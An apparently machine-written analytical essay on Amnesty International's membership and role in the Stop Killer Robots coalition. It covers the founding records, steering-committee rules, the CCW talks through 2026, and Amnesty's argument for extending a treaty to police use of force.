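# Amnesty International in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

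## What the Campaign is and what it wants

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International was a member when the Campaign launched in 2013, later joined its steering committee, and is often described as a co-founder. How much these descriptions mean depends on how the coalition works.

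An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call it a "killer robot". One example is a drone that flies to an area, searches the ground with a heat sensor and strikes whatever matches a stored profile. The person who launched it may not know what it will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone does not fit the definition, because a person still picks the target. News reports, including JURIST's *HRW* (2016) and Al Arabiya English's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021), draw the same contrast with existing drones.

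The definition doesn't require advanced AI, and some weapons that meet it are old. Human Rights Watch notes in *Killer Robots* that militaries have had some autonomous weapons systems for years, but only of certain types, and with limits on where and for how long they operate. The Campaign worries about weapons that operate outside those limits.

### Who belongs, and how

Representatives of seven NGOs set up the Campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, and it launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. Its launch release (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013) listed nine organisations on the steering committee: Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Article 36, Association for Aid and Relief Japan, Mines Action Canada and IKV Pax Christi.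 Amnesty was not among them. The release does not identify which seven of the nine met in New York.

Several of these groups had worked on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They organised the Campaign in the same way, with a broad coalition, a small committee to run it, and one organisation to do the daily work.

Any NGO can apply to join the Campaign, and there is no fee. Under Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures* (2021), members commit to working for the Campaign's treaty and following a code of conduct, and universities and similar bodies can become academic partners. Membership therefore shows that an organisation agrees with the goal, but says little about how much work it does.

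The steering committee takes the main decisions. It had nine members at the launch and eleven by the end of 2018. Organisations can apply for a seat. When Stop Killer Robots (2023) recruited new members, it welcomed candidates that had not yet joined the Campaign but intended to, so a seat does not show that an organisation belonged to the Campaign from the start.

As coordinator from 2012 to 2021, Human Rights Watch ran the Campaign day to day. Mary Wareham, one of its employees, filled the role for most of that period. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018*, the coalition had no dedicated staff until June 2018, when it hired a project officer who worked from the offices of Mines Action Canada in Ottawa. In January 2019 it added a media manager in Geneva and a consultant in San Francisco who dealt with technology workers. The Campaign was not yet a legal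 entity, and Mines Action Canada acted as its legal and fiscal sponsor. It is now a registered association in Geneva with an executive director and its own staff, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*.

The day before the Campaign's launch, 60 people from 33 NGOs in ten countries attended a conference in London. This is the nearest figure for the coalition's initial size, as the launch release gives no membership total. The Campaign had 68 member NGOs in 29 countries in January 2017 and 100 in 54 countries at the end of 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *CCW Policy Brief November 2020* (2020) gives a figure of more than 165 in 65 countries, and by 2026 the Campaign counted more than 300 members in over 75 countries.

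The 2026 membership total includes academic partners as well as NGOs, so it is not quite comparable with the earlier ones. The Campaign also paid for some of the activity behind the growth through a programme of small grants, which began in 2018 and supported 69 projects in 34 countries within a year. It credited the programme with driving the rise in membership since January 2017, but the first grants went out only in April 2018, so they cannot explain all of it.

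### From a ban to prohibition plus regulation

The Campaign's first demand, in 2013, was a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", through both a treaty and national laws. "Pre-emptive" meant before anyone had fielded the weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2013) described in its own launch release as "potential future weapons". The 1995 ban on blinding lasers was a precedent, because states adopted it before those weapons had spread.

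The Campaign argued for a ban on the grounds that a machine would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians, or to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. It also argued that if a machine killed unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should be held responsible. The Campaign feared an arms race, and it expected governments to go to war more readily once fewer of their own soldiers were at risk.

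In October 2019, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) was still making its original demand, telling the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was working to "preemptively ban" these weapons, although it also asked for a treaty to preserve human control. The demand changed a month later in the Campaign's *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which Bonnie Docherty, of Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School, wrote with help from her students. She proposed a treaty covering every weapon whose target "is determined by sensor processing, not by humans". The treaty would prohibit some of these weapons outright and place duties on states regarding the rest.

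The treaty would be based on "meaningful human control", the Campaign's standard that a person must understand and decide on each use of force, not merely press a button. Docherty broke the standard into components that can be checked. Operators should understand the surroundings, know what the system might treat as a target, and have enough time to think. The system should be predictable and reliable, pass relevant information back, and let a person step in after activation. Commanders can also limit how long it runs, the area it covers, and the kinds of target it can attack. No single component is enough, and Docherty left open which ones a treaty should require.

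She also defended the wording. A few states preferred "judgment" or "intervention", but she thought "control" was stronger and more familiar in international law, and that "meaningful" ruled out control that exists only on paper.

The paper suggested that the treaty "could" also ban systems that select and attack people, even under meaningful human control. Such systems represent a person by data such as weight, heat or sound, and Docherty argued that killing on that basis violates human dignity, an idea the Campaign later developed under the name "digital dehumanisation". In its guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), the Campaign went further and asked governments to call for a prohibition on systems designed to target humans. It also changed its conditions for joining. Organisations that joined in 2013 had to support a ban, while the 2021 rules required members to endorse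 a treaty "prohibiting and regulating" autonomous weapons.

Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* sets out the present position, which the drone with the heat sensor can illustrate. The treaty would prohibit the drone if nobody could limit where or how long it hunts, or if it could change its own type of target in mid-flight without human approval. The treaty would also prohibit it if its stored profile were a human body, even with a competent operator in control. The treaty would allow it, subject to rules, if it hunted only tanks, in a small area, for a short time, under an operator who understood it.

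The newer demand mostly expands on the call for a ban rather than retreating from it. The 2013 demand covered only fully autonomous weapons and proposed no rules for less autonomous ones. The newer one covers those too, and its prohibition on targeting people has no equivalent in the launch release, but it is harder to sum up in a slogan.

Some governments support a weaker version of this approach. The Arms Control Association's *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes growing support for a "two-tier approach" that would prohibit systems that cannot comply with international humanitarian law and regulate the others. That law, which governs how wars are fought, generally lets soldiers attack enemy fighters, so a machine that could reliably identify fighters might pass this test and still fail the Campaign's.

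International human rights law sets out what states owe people at all times, including in policing. It is much stricter about killing than humanitarian law, and allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort, to protect life. A treaty confined to humanitarian law would not cover armed police robots. Docherty chose the phrase "use of force" for the proposed treaty's general obligation so that it would cover law enforcement as well as war, and she noted that the two bodies of law might need different treatment.

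### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that meet in Geneva. They decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto. The Campaign has complained about this for years. Wareham wrote in the 2018 report that the consensus rule produced "lowest-common denominator decisions", after Russia, the United States, Australia, Israel and South Korea had repeatedly dismissed calls for negotiations. Al Arabiya English reported that the CCW's Review Conference in December 2021 ended with an agreement to continue discussions.

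A group of government experts then had until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. It finished on 5 September 2026 with a text that describes the weapons, affirms the need for human control and judgement, and includes some restrictions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the cuts made at the insistence of certain states, including Russia and the United States. The group narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone, and removed references to design, development, ethics, predictability and reliability. Those cuts excluded policing from the text and removed two components of the Campaign's idea of control. Human Rights Watch still thought the remaining text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

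The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

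*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on its last night. At around two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold's account is partisan, because he works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, confirmed the change of verb to the news agency AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

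The experts have no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They will report back in 2028, and the instrument they develop could be binding or optional. Thoni expected the work to settle which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows states to regulate, so this two-part structure may survive without the original wording. The Campaign called the result a "watered-down mandate". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

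Support for such rules was broad. Midway through the conference, the Campaign counted 98 states in favour (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives "some 100". Other totals measure other things. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) counted more than 120 countries that backed calls to negotiate a treaty, in the CCW or elsewhere. In September 2026, it counted 76 that supported moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were CCW parties, already a majority of the 128 parties.

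The United States, Russia and Israel openly opposed binding rules. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also opposed them. This evidence is weaker because the diplomats are unnamed. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

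Some civil society groups now want to pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined it.

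## Founding member and steering-committee member

Amnesty International can be called a founder of the Campaign only in the sense that it had joined by the launch in April 2013. It did not help set up the coalition in October 2012 or lead it at the launch.

Amnesty was not among the seven organisations that set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in New York. According to the Campaign's launch release, all seven came from its first steering committee, on which Amnesty had no seat. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Rasha Abdul Rahim*, Abdul-Rahim, who later represented Amnesty on the committee, says Amnesty joined in 2013, which was after the New York meeting.

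### The conference of 22 April 2013

According to Wareham's (2013) *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, the steering committee held its London conference at the Human Rights Action Centre, in the offices of Amnesty's British section, the day before the launch. Wareham later put attendance at about 65 people from 30 groups. Some groups had already joined the Campaign, and others wanted to know more before deciding.

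Asterisks in the list of participants mark 13 NGOs as members of the Campaign. Eight of them sat on the steering committee. The other five were Amnesty, Handicap International, the American peace group CODEPINK, the German group Facing Finance and an Egyptian group called Protection. The ninth committee member, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, is not on the list, so the 13 were only the members who attended.

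Wareham dated her report 30 August, four months after the conference, so its asterisks might also mark organisations that signed up over the summer. But in the conference's closing session, Brian Wood, who managed Amnesty's arms control work, thanked "everyone who pursued Amnesty to endorse and join". ("Pursued" may be a slip for "persuaded".) Amnesty had evidently made its decision by that afternoon. Wood was talking about lobbying governments when he said "We will join the effort", so the future tense doesn't mean Amnesty was still undecided. If Abdul-Rahim has the year right, Amnesty joined between 1 January and 22 April 2013.

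His thanks also make it hard to see Amnesty as one of the Campaign's creators, since other people had recruited it. Its role in the rest of the day is consistent with this. Amnesty sent four staff, none of whom led a workshop: Wood, the policy adviser Avner Gidron, the researcher Helen Hughes, and Oliver Sprague of the British section, who gave the welcome and explained the practical arrangements. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch thanked Amnesty for hosting, but said the main organisers were Laura Boillot of Article 36 and two of his own colleagues, Wareham and Kate Castenson. The steering committee would then turn the day's discussions into a work plan. Wood said Amnesty still had to explain to its own movement what the weapons were and why they needed banning, and would have to talk to the committee about this.

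Hosting the conference and speaking at it would not have made Amnesty a member. Anna MacDonald of Oxfam spoke straight after Wood, but Oxfam has no asterisk. Goose told the whole audience that they were "present at the creation", but the audience included groups that had not joined.

For some time after the launch, Amnesty described itself simply as a member. Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing the threat of killer robots* named Amnesty among the Campaign's British members in November 2013, when CCW states agreed to hold their first talks on the weapons. Wood, Abdul-Rahim and their colleague Peter Splinter attended those talks in May 2014 as part of a delegation of 40 campaigners, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons Experts meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014). In its statement to the meeting,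 Amnesty International (2014) invited diplomats to the Campaign's side events and called itself "a member".

### From member to "co-founder"

In its early years, the Campaign described organisations from its original steering committee as founders. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014) calls Human Rights Watch and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control co-founders, and the Nobel Women's Initiative a founding member. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for More Serious Action on Killer Robots* (2015) calls PAX, formerly IKV Pax Christi, a co-founder. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), which covers that April's talks in Geneva, adds Article 36 and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. All six were on the committee at the launch.

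The descriptions of Amnesty as a founder came later. On an undated web page, Stop Killer Robots describes it as "part of our story from the beginning" and "a co-founder". The page gives a total of more than 180 member NGOs, so it probably dates from after November 2020, when the total was lower. In February 2023, Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* called Amnesty "a founding member".

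"Founding member" is fair if it means one of the first organisations to join. "Co-founder" is misleading, because most readers will take it to mean that Amnesty helped to create the Campaign. The argument for "co-founder" is that a coalition doesn't amount to much until organisations join it, and that Amnesty joined before the public launch and provided the building for the conference. But if joining is enough, CODEPINK and Facing Finance were co-founders too, and the word no longer distinguishes the organisations that started the Campaign from those they recruited.

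In August 2018, Computer Weekly's *Amnesty International backs campaign to ban killer robots* reported that Amnesty "has given its backing" to the Campaign, as if it were a new supporter. Amnesty had been a member for more than five years. The occasion for the article was a CCW meeting that week, at which Amnesty planned to call for binding rules. Amnesty's press release, *UN: Decisive action needed to ban killer robots*, contains the same remarks by Abdul-Rahim about drones that fire tear gas, and refers to "Amnesty International and its partners in the Campaign".

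### When Amnesty took its seat

The date Amnesty joined the steering committee is less certain, but it was between October 2015 and October 2018. The committee still had its original nine members on 20 October 2015. By October 2018 it had added Amnesty and Seguridad Humana en Latinoamérica y el Caribe (SEHLAC), a network of Latin American and Caribbean NGOs, bringing the total to eleven, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018).

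The committee met at least twice in that period. Wareham (2018) mentions a meeting in New York on 16 October 2017 in an earlier report, also titled *Report on Activities*, on the talks of November 2017. She mentions another meeting on 7 and 8 April 2018, but does not say in either passage who took part. Ara Marcen Naval of Amnesty spoke at one of the Campaign's side events in November 2017, which shows that Amnesty was active in the Campaign but not that it had a seat on the committee.

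The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Terms of Reference* (2018), the steering committee's rules as of October 2018, give the committee's membership as ten but list eleven organisations. Eleven is correct, because a separate membership list from the same month has six international organisations, one regional network and four national organisations. The committee had updated the rules periodically since 2013, so perhaps someone added a new member to the list without changing the number. If so, either Amnesty or SEHLAC had joined the committee recently, but it is unclear which.

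Amnesty also sits on the steering committee of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a national group whose committee is separate from the global one. Cole, Donaldson and colleagues (2022) wrote to the British government on behalf of the UK committee, and one of the five signatories was Oliver Feeley-Sprague of Amnesty International UK. His signature does not show when Amnesty joined the global committee.

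### What a seat confers

Under the 2018 terms, the steering committee approved the budget, fundraising proposals and financial reports, set strategy and policy, and oversaw the staff. It also approved anything the Campaign published in its own name, decided which NGOs could join, and appointed its own new members. Ordinary members could expect the committee to consult them before making a significant change to core policy that was relevant to them, but they had no vote.

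Control of the budget mattered more by 2018 than a few years earlier. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots raised about $1.2 million for its projects in 2019, mostly from anonymous donors. Its earlier foundation grants included one of $25,000 in the 2017 financial year. The committee did not handle the money. The coordinator and Mines Action Canada both had to sign for each payment, and Mines Action Canada sent the committee a quarterly report.

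The committee tried to meet in person twice a year, in April and October, and in 2018 it agreed to hold a conference call every six weeks as well. Members were unpaid. If an organisation missed more than three meetings in a row, or did not answer the committee's messages for more than six months, the other members would review its position and might ask it to step down.

The committee decided by consensus where it could and otherwise by a simple majority of the members present. For example, if Amnesty had proposed a Campaign briefing on armed police drones and some members had thought it a distraction from warfare, the eleven members would first have looked for a version that everyone could accept. If that failed, they would have voted, and with all eleven present Amnesty would have needed six votes, including its own.

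Attendance could change the result. A meeting in person could take decisions if more than half the committee attended, which required at least six members. With six present, a majority was four, so Amnesty and three allies could have approved the briefing against two opponents while five organisations were away. If one of the four had abstained, the proposal would have failed despite a vote of three to two in its favour, because three is only half of the six present.

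If the committee had dealt with the matter by email, silence would have counted as agreement, so members who never opened the message would have helped Amnesty. The main protection against surprises was that members were supposed to receive drafts at least a week before a decision, except for urgent items such as press statements.

Under these rules, no single member could block a decision, whereas a single state can do so in the CCW. Amnesty also got no extra votes for its size. In 2018 it described itself as a movement of more than 7 million people in over 150 countries and territories, but it had one vote out of eleven, the same as Article 36, which called itself a "small and effective team".

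### Who sits on the committee, and who has represented Amnesty

The committee still had the same mix of international, regional and national members in or after August 2019, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 140 NGOs in 61 countries. It has changed considerably since. In July 2025, Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee* named nine organisations:

| Organisation | April 2013 to October 2015 | October 2018 | July 2025 |
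|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 36 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mines Action Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PAX (formerly IKV Pax Christi) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Association for Aid and Relief Japan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobel Women's Initiative | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pugwash Conferences | Yes | Yes | No |
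| Women's International League for Peace and Freedom | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amnesty International | No | Yes | Yes |
| SEHLAC | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation (Nigeria) | No | No | Yes |
| Protection (Egypt and France) | No | No | Yes |

The introduction to the 2025 page mentions three international NGOs, a regional network and six national NGOs, ten in total, but the page lists only five national NGOs. Either the list is missing one or the introduction is out of date.

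Four of the steering committee's nine original members have left, while Amnesty, which joined later, remains. The two newest members fit an aim in the 2018 terms to bring in more NGOs from the Global South, particularly Africa and the Middle East. Like Amnesty, Protection was an ordinary member at the 2013 conference and gained a seat some years later.

The committee has also changed how it works. In 2018 it had "little interest" in appointing a chair and suggested that members might take turns running meetings, but Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) opens with a message from the chair of the steering committee. The voting rules may also have changed since 2018. The Campaign provides its terms of reference on request.

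Amnesty named only Abdul-Rahim as its representative in October 2018, while the other ten organisations each named two people. She had worked on armed drones and on the campaign for the Arms Trade Treaty, the 2013 agreement on international arms sales. She began to look more closely at autonomous weapons when Amnesty joined the Campaign. She kept the seat after she became deputy director of Amnesty Tech, the organisation's technology programme, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *Rasha Abdul Rahim*. By then she also led its team on artificial intelligence and big data.

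Verity Coyle held the seat after her. According to the Stimson Center's *Verity Coyle*, she sat on the global committee for Amnesty and had previously managed the 2018 and 2019 reports of a project that monitors the Arms Trade Treaty. She is therefore unlikely to have taken over before 2019. Human Rights Watch's *Verity Coyle* records that she was Amnesty's senior adviser on military, policing and security matters until she left for Human Rights Watch. The Campaign's 2025 list names Amnesty but not its representative, so it does not show who followed her.

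## Work with Human Rights Watch and other members

Until 2021 Human Rights Watch provided the Campaign's coordinator and most of its legal research. Amnesty had a narrower role. Its staff argued above all that a treaty should cover policing as well as war, and its national sections took the Campaign's demands to their own governments and supporters.

### Who did what

In November 2012, five months before the campaign's launch, Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a pre-emptive ban. According to Wareham's record of the London conference, Goose said that the US Department of Defense issued a directive on these weapons shortly after the report. He called the directive the first explicit written policy from any government but did not claim that the report had prompted it.

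Docherty's two jobs connected the legal work to Harvard Law School, where she teaches in the International Human Rights Clinic. Human Rights Watch and the clinic publish reports together. According to Common Dreams (2022), their 40-page report from November 2022 urged governments to find a better forum than the CCW.

Mines Action Canada held the bank account that received the Campaign's private donations, and Human Rights Watch sponsored the Campaign's charitable fundraising in the United States. According to the Campaign, no government contributed money until September 2018, when Austria gave €6,500.

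Article 36 concentrated on policy, and Amnesty credits it with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". In April 2015, Article 36 published a paper arguing that every individual attack requires such control, according to a release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). The group's *Key elements of meaningful human control* recommends that states begin by working out what form of human control they consider necessary.

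The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which four academics had founded in 2009, brought scientists to the campaign. Its chair, Noel Sharkey, said in London that raising the alarm had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" until NGOs joined in. ICRAC was then gathering signatures for a scientists' statement. That October, experts from 37 countries questioned in an open letter whether robots could meet the legal requirements for using force. Amnesty later quoted the letter, which was about weapons in general, in its own work on policing.

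Amnesty's contribution is harder to find in the Campaign's records because its national sections did much of the work. Amnesty International Ireland (2021) publicised the case for a treaty in November 2021, a month before the CCW's group of government experts was due to discuss whether to negotiate one. Amnesty International USA's brief for the 2020 elections recommended treaty negotiations and referred readers to a Human Rights Watch report as well as Amnesty's own. Amnesty also had specialists in both technology and arms control. One of them, Matt Mahmoudi, appears in a video on the Stop Killer Robots website.

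In Geneva, Amnesty was a small presence. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2018) lists 40 people for that April's CCW meeting:

| Organisation | People listed |
|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | 10 |
| ICRAC | 7 |
| Article 36 | 5 |
| PAX | 3 |
| Women's International League for Peace and Freedom | 3 |
| Amnesty International | 2 |
| Mines Action Canada | 2 |
| Facing Finance | 2 |
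| Six others | 1 each |

The figure for Human Rights Watch overstates its staff because it includes outsiders such as Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of artificial intelligence. But the choice of speakers also suggests that Amnesty was in the background. Human Rights Watch, ICRAC and Article 36 all spoke at the Campaign's two side events that week, and Amnesty did not. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), the same three groups supplied speakers for a media briefing in New York in October 2015, alongside Walsh, with PAX moderating. Amnesty did speak at a side event in November 2017.

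### The Campaign's own staff

Until the Campaign hired its own staff in 2018, it relied on Wareham, which made it difficult to tell the coalition from its largest contributor. Google promised in June 2018 not to design or deploy artificial intelligence for use in weapons, after protests by its employees and consultations with "the campaign coordinator", who was also a Human Rights Watch employee.

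The first hires took over support work, such as finance, logistics and dealing with the media. Over the same period the Campaign paid for 29 campaigners from 22 countries to attend diplomatic meetings and held its first global meeting, in Berlin in March 2019. New funding made much of this possible, so the growth was not due only to the new staff.

Leadership took longer to change, because Human Rights Watch remained coordinator until 2021.

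### An early disagreement about drones

Some members worried from the beginning that the Campaign's demand might make remotely piloted armed drones look acceptable by comparison, because a person still decides whom they kill. Peter Asaro of ICRAC reported this worry from the ethics workshop in London. He answered that opposing one weapon did not stop anyone from opposing another.

Wareham said the Campaign would not extend its demand to armed drones but would work on wording that everyone could accept. She called this "an evolving aspect of our campaign" and asked members to email if the Campaign's statements made them uncomfortable.

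In October 2013 Amnesty published an investigation of American drone strikes in Pakistan, and it later used the strikes in its case against autonomous weapons. People had controlled those drones, yet the United States had not launched the investigations Amnesty demanded. Amnesty argued that removing the operator would make accountability even harder. That is plausible, but the example also shows that having a human operator does little to guarantee accountability.

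### Policing and human rights law

At the London conference, Wood said a ban should draw on human rights law and the rules on the use of force as well as humanitarian law, and should also apply outside armed conflict. Amnesty developed the point in a written statement to the UN Human Rights Council in May 2014, calling for a prohibition that included "less-lethal" robots, which fire things like tear gas, rubber bullets or electric-shock darts (Amnesty International, 2014). These weapons can kill, and police forces are more likely to buy them than missiles.

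Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a briefing published for the CCW's meeting of 13 to 17 April 2015, set out five issues: the CCW's limited scope, the rules on police use of force, existing police robots, the need for independent weapons reviews, and accountability. According to its own report (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015), the Campaign sent 50 people from a dozen member groups to the meeting. It also promoted the briefing in its press release.

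The section on existing robots draws on manufacturers' brochures that Amnesty had gathered, some from arms and security fairs. A Spanish company was selling RiotBot, which it described as the first robot designed specifically for riot control and showed armed with launchers for pepper projectiles. An American drone called ShadowHawk could carry a shotgun or grenade launchers. A sheriff's office in Texas had unveiled one in 2011, initially for surveillance.

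Amnesty acknowledged that people still controlled these machines' targeting and firing, so they were not autonomous weapons. But its conclusion cited ShadowHawk as having "fully autonomous functions". Earlier, the briefing attributes those functions to the drone's avionics, which suggests that ShadowHawk could fly itself, not that it could choose whom to shoot. The brochures are therefore good evidence that companies wanted to sell armed robots to the police, but weaker evidence that autonomous ones were close.

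By August 2018, Amnesty International had reported that Israel had recently used semi-autonomous drones to fire tear gas at protesters in Gaza. Abdul-Rahim said that drones able to fire electric-shock darts and pepper projectiles also existed, and that governments had "largely overlooked" the police use of autonomous weapons. Amnesty had made the same complaint in *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* (2015), the press release for its briefing.

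### The same drone under two bodies of law

Suppose that a drone of this kind became fully autonomous, so that once an officer launched it, its software decided whom to fire at.

States may not use tear gas in armed conflict, whether a person or a program aims it. If the drone fired electric-shock darts, the ordinary rules of humanitarian law would require it to distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and avoid harm to civilians that was excessive compared with the military gain. But if it correctly identified an enemy soldier who had not surrendered and was not out of action through injury, it could generally fire without first trying less forceful means.

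Now suppose police launch the drone over a demonstration and a man throws a bottle. Tear gas may be lawful here, so the drone passes the test it failed on the battlefield. It must still pass several others, which Amnesty took mainly from two UN documents, the 1979 Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials and the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms.

Police may use force only when strictly necessary, and should try non-violent means first as far as possible. The drone would therefore have to judge whether a warning or negotiation might work, or whether the man was already leaving. If force were unavoidable, the drone would have to choose the least harmful option likely to succeed. Gas drifts, so firing it because of one man could injure dozens of people who had done nothing. Afterwards, the police would have to get medical help to anyone hurt and investigate any death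 or serious injury.

The threshold would be even higher if there were a shotgun on board. Police may fire at people only in narrow circumstances, chiefly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, which a thrown bottle would rarely pose. They may intend to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

The example shows why Amnesty thought humanitarian law was not enough. A machine that recognised its targets perfectly could satisfy much of that law and still be useless for policing, which depends on deciding whether to use force at all.

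Amnesty went further and claimed that no machine could do this, describing negotiation, persuasion and the understanding of crowds as "inherently human skills which cannot be automated". This prediction looks less secure now that software can hold a conversation. Amnesty's argument about responsibility depends less on what machines can do. Nobody can punish a drone, and Amnesty argued that neither the programmer nor the commander could reasonably foresee how it would react in every situation.

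If states would not agree to a ban, Amnesty wanted them at least to suspend work on the weapons. It also wanted any state seeking such a weapon to prove first that each specific use would be lawful. In 2014 Amnesty asked for proof "beyond reasonable doubt", a phrase it left out of the 2015 briefing.

### Was the argument Amnesty's own?

Amnesty introduced the argument with others, if it introduced it at all. Wood spoke at the end of the London conference. Earlier that day, Docherty had reported that the biggest theme of the legal workshop was the need to broaden the Campaign's scope to human rights law and law enforcement. Otherwise, she said, a government might say that a situation was not an armed conflict and the rules did not apply. Richard Moyes of Article 36 reported questions about policing and non-lethal attacks, and Asaro raised the possibility of autonomous systems that arrest or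 tear-gas people.

Moyes, Docherty and Asaro were summarising discussions held on the understanding that nobody would attribute remarks to individuals, so the record does not show who first raised policing. One of the four people Amnesty had at the conference could have done so in a workshop.

Before Amnesty published on the subject, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, warned in May 2013 that governments could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations. On 12 May 2014, less than three weeks before Amnesty's statement to the Human Rights Council, Human Rights Watch released *Shaking the Foundations*, on the human rights implications of killer robots. Amnesty's 2015 briefing credits both and repeats Human Rights Watch's argument that autonomous weapons would leave an "accountability gap" and deny victims a remedy.

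Amnesty mostly added detail and persistence. It applied the standards for police officers step by step, collected evidence about products on sale, and insisted that a ban include less-lethal weapons. It was still making the case in 2018, while the talks in Geneva remained focused on war. The idea then entered the Campaign's proposed treaty through Docherty's "use of force" wording. Amnesty probably helped keep the coalition's attention on the subject, but Human Rights Watch deserves at least as much credit for the treaty language.

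### The objection that the CCW is about war

This argument is difficult to make in Geneva because the CCW's first article excludes "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots", on the ground that these are not armed conflicts. States set this limit in 2001, when they extended the convention to civil wars. Diplomats could therefore correctly tell Amnesty that the policing problem it raised was outside the convention's scope.

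Amnesty raised the exclusion as the first of its five issues and gave two replies. Its practical reply was that war and policing cannot be kept separate. Weapons built for war end up with the police, soldiers carry out police work, and human rights law continues to apply during armed conflict. In Gaza, for example, an army used drones against protesters.

Amnesty also replied that the CCW need not be the only forum. It wanted the Human Rights Council to keep working on the issue and asked governments to send human rights experts to Geneva. It also proposed an informal working group on human rights within the CCW. This group could have informed the debate, but it would not have changed the convention's scope, so any resulting protocol would still have excluded riots unless states agreed otherwise.

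Some governments suggested that weapons reviews could regulate autonomous weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions (also the name of the NGO) requires states to check whether a new weapon of war would be lawful. Amnesty replied that few countries had formal procedures for these reviews, and that the duty did not extend to police equipment. It wanted an independent body to test both military weapons and police equipment.

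The objection has largely prevailed in the CCW, whose experts confined their final text in September 2026 to humanitarian law. The Campaign has had more opportunity to raise human rights at the UN General Assembly, which includes states outside the CCW. In 2024 the Assembly voted to hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. Stop Killer Robots (2024) welcomed them as a chance to discuss ethical and human rights concerns missing from the CCW talks in Geneva, but complained that a few states had weakened the resolution and kept formal work on an instrument inside the CCW.

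Amnesty and Human Rights Watch had both lost patience with the Geneva talks by then. After the December 2021 talks failed to produce a negotiating mandate, Coyle, then at Amnesty, said in remarks published by Amnesty International UK that it was time for "committed states" to take the lead. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued for another forum eleven months later. When the New York consultations opened on 12 May 2025, Docherty was due to present a new report at an event with Amnesty, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

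### Publicity and joint appeals

In December 2018, an Ipsos poll commissioned by the Campaign found that 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. Amnesty publicised the poll on 22 January 2019. Amnesty International USA's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* (2019) links to an Ipsos page with "Human Rights Watch" in its address, which suggests that outsiders closely associated the Campaign with Human Rights Watch, its coordinator.

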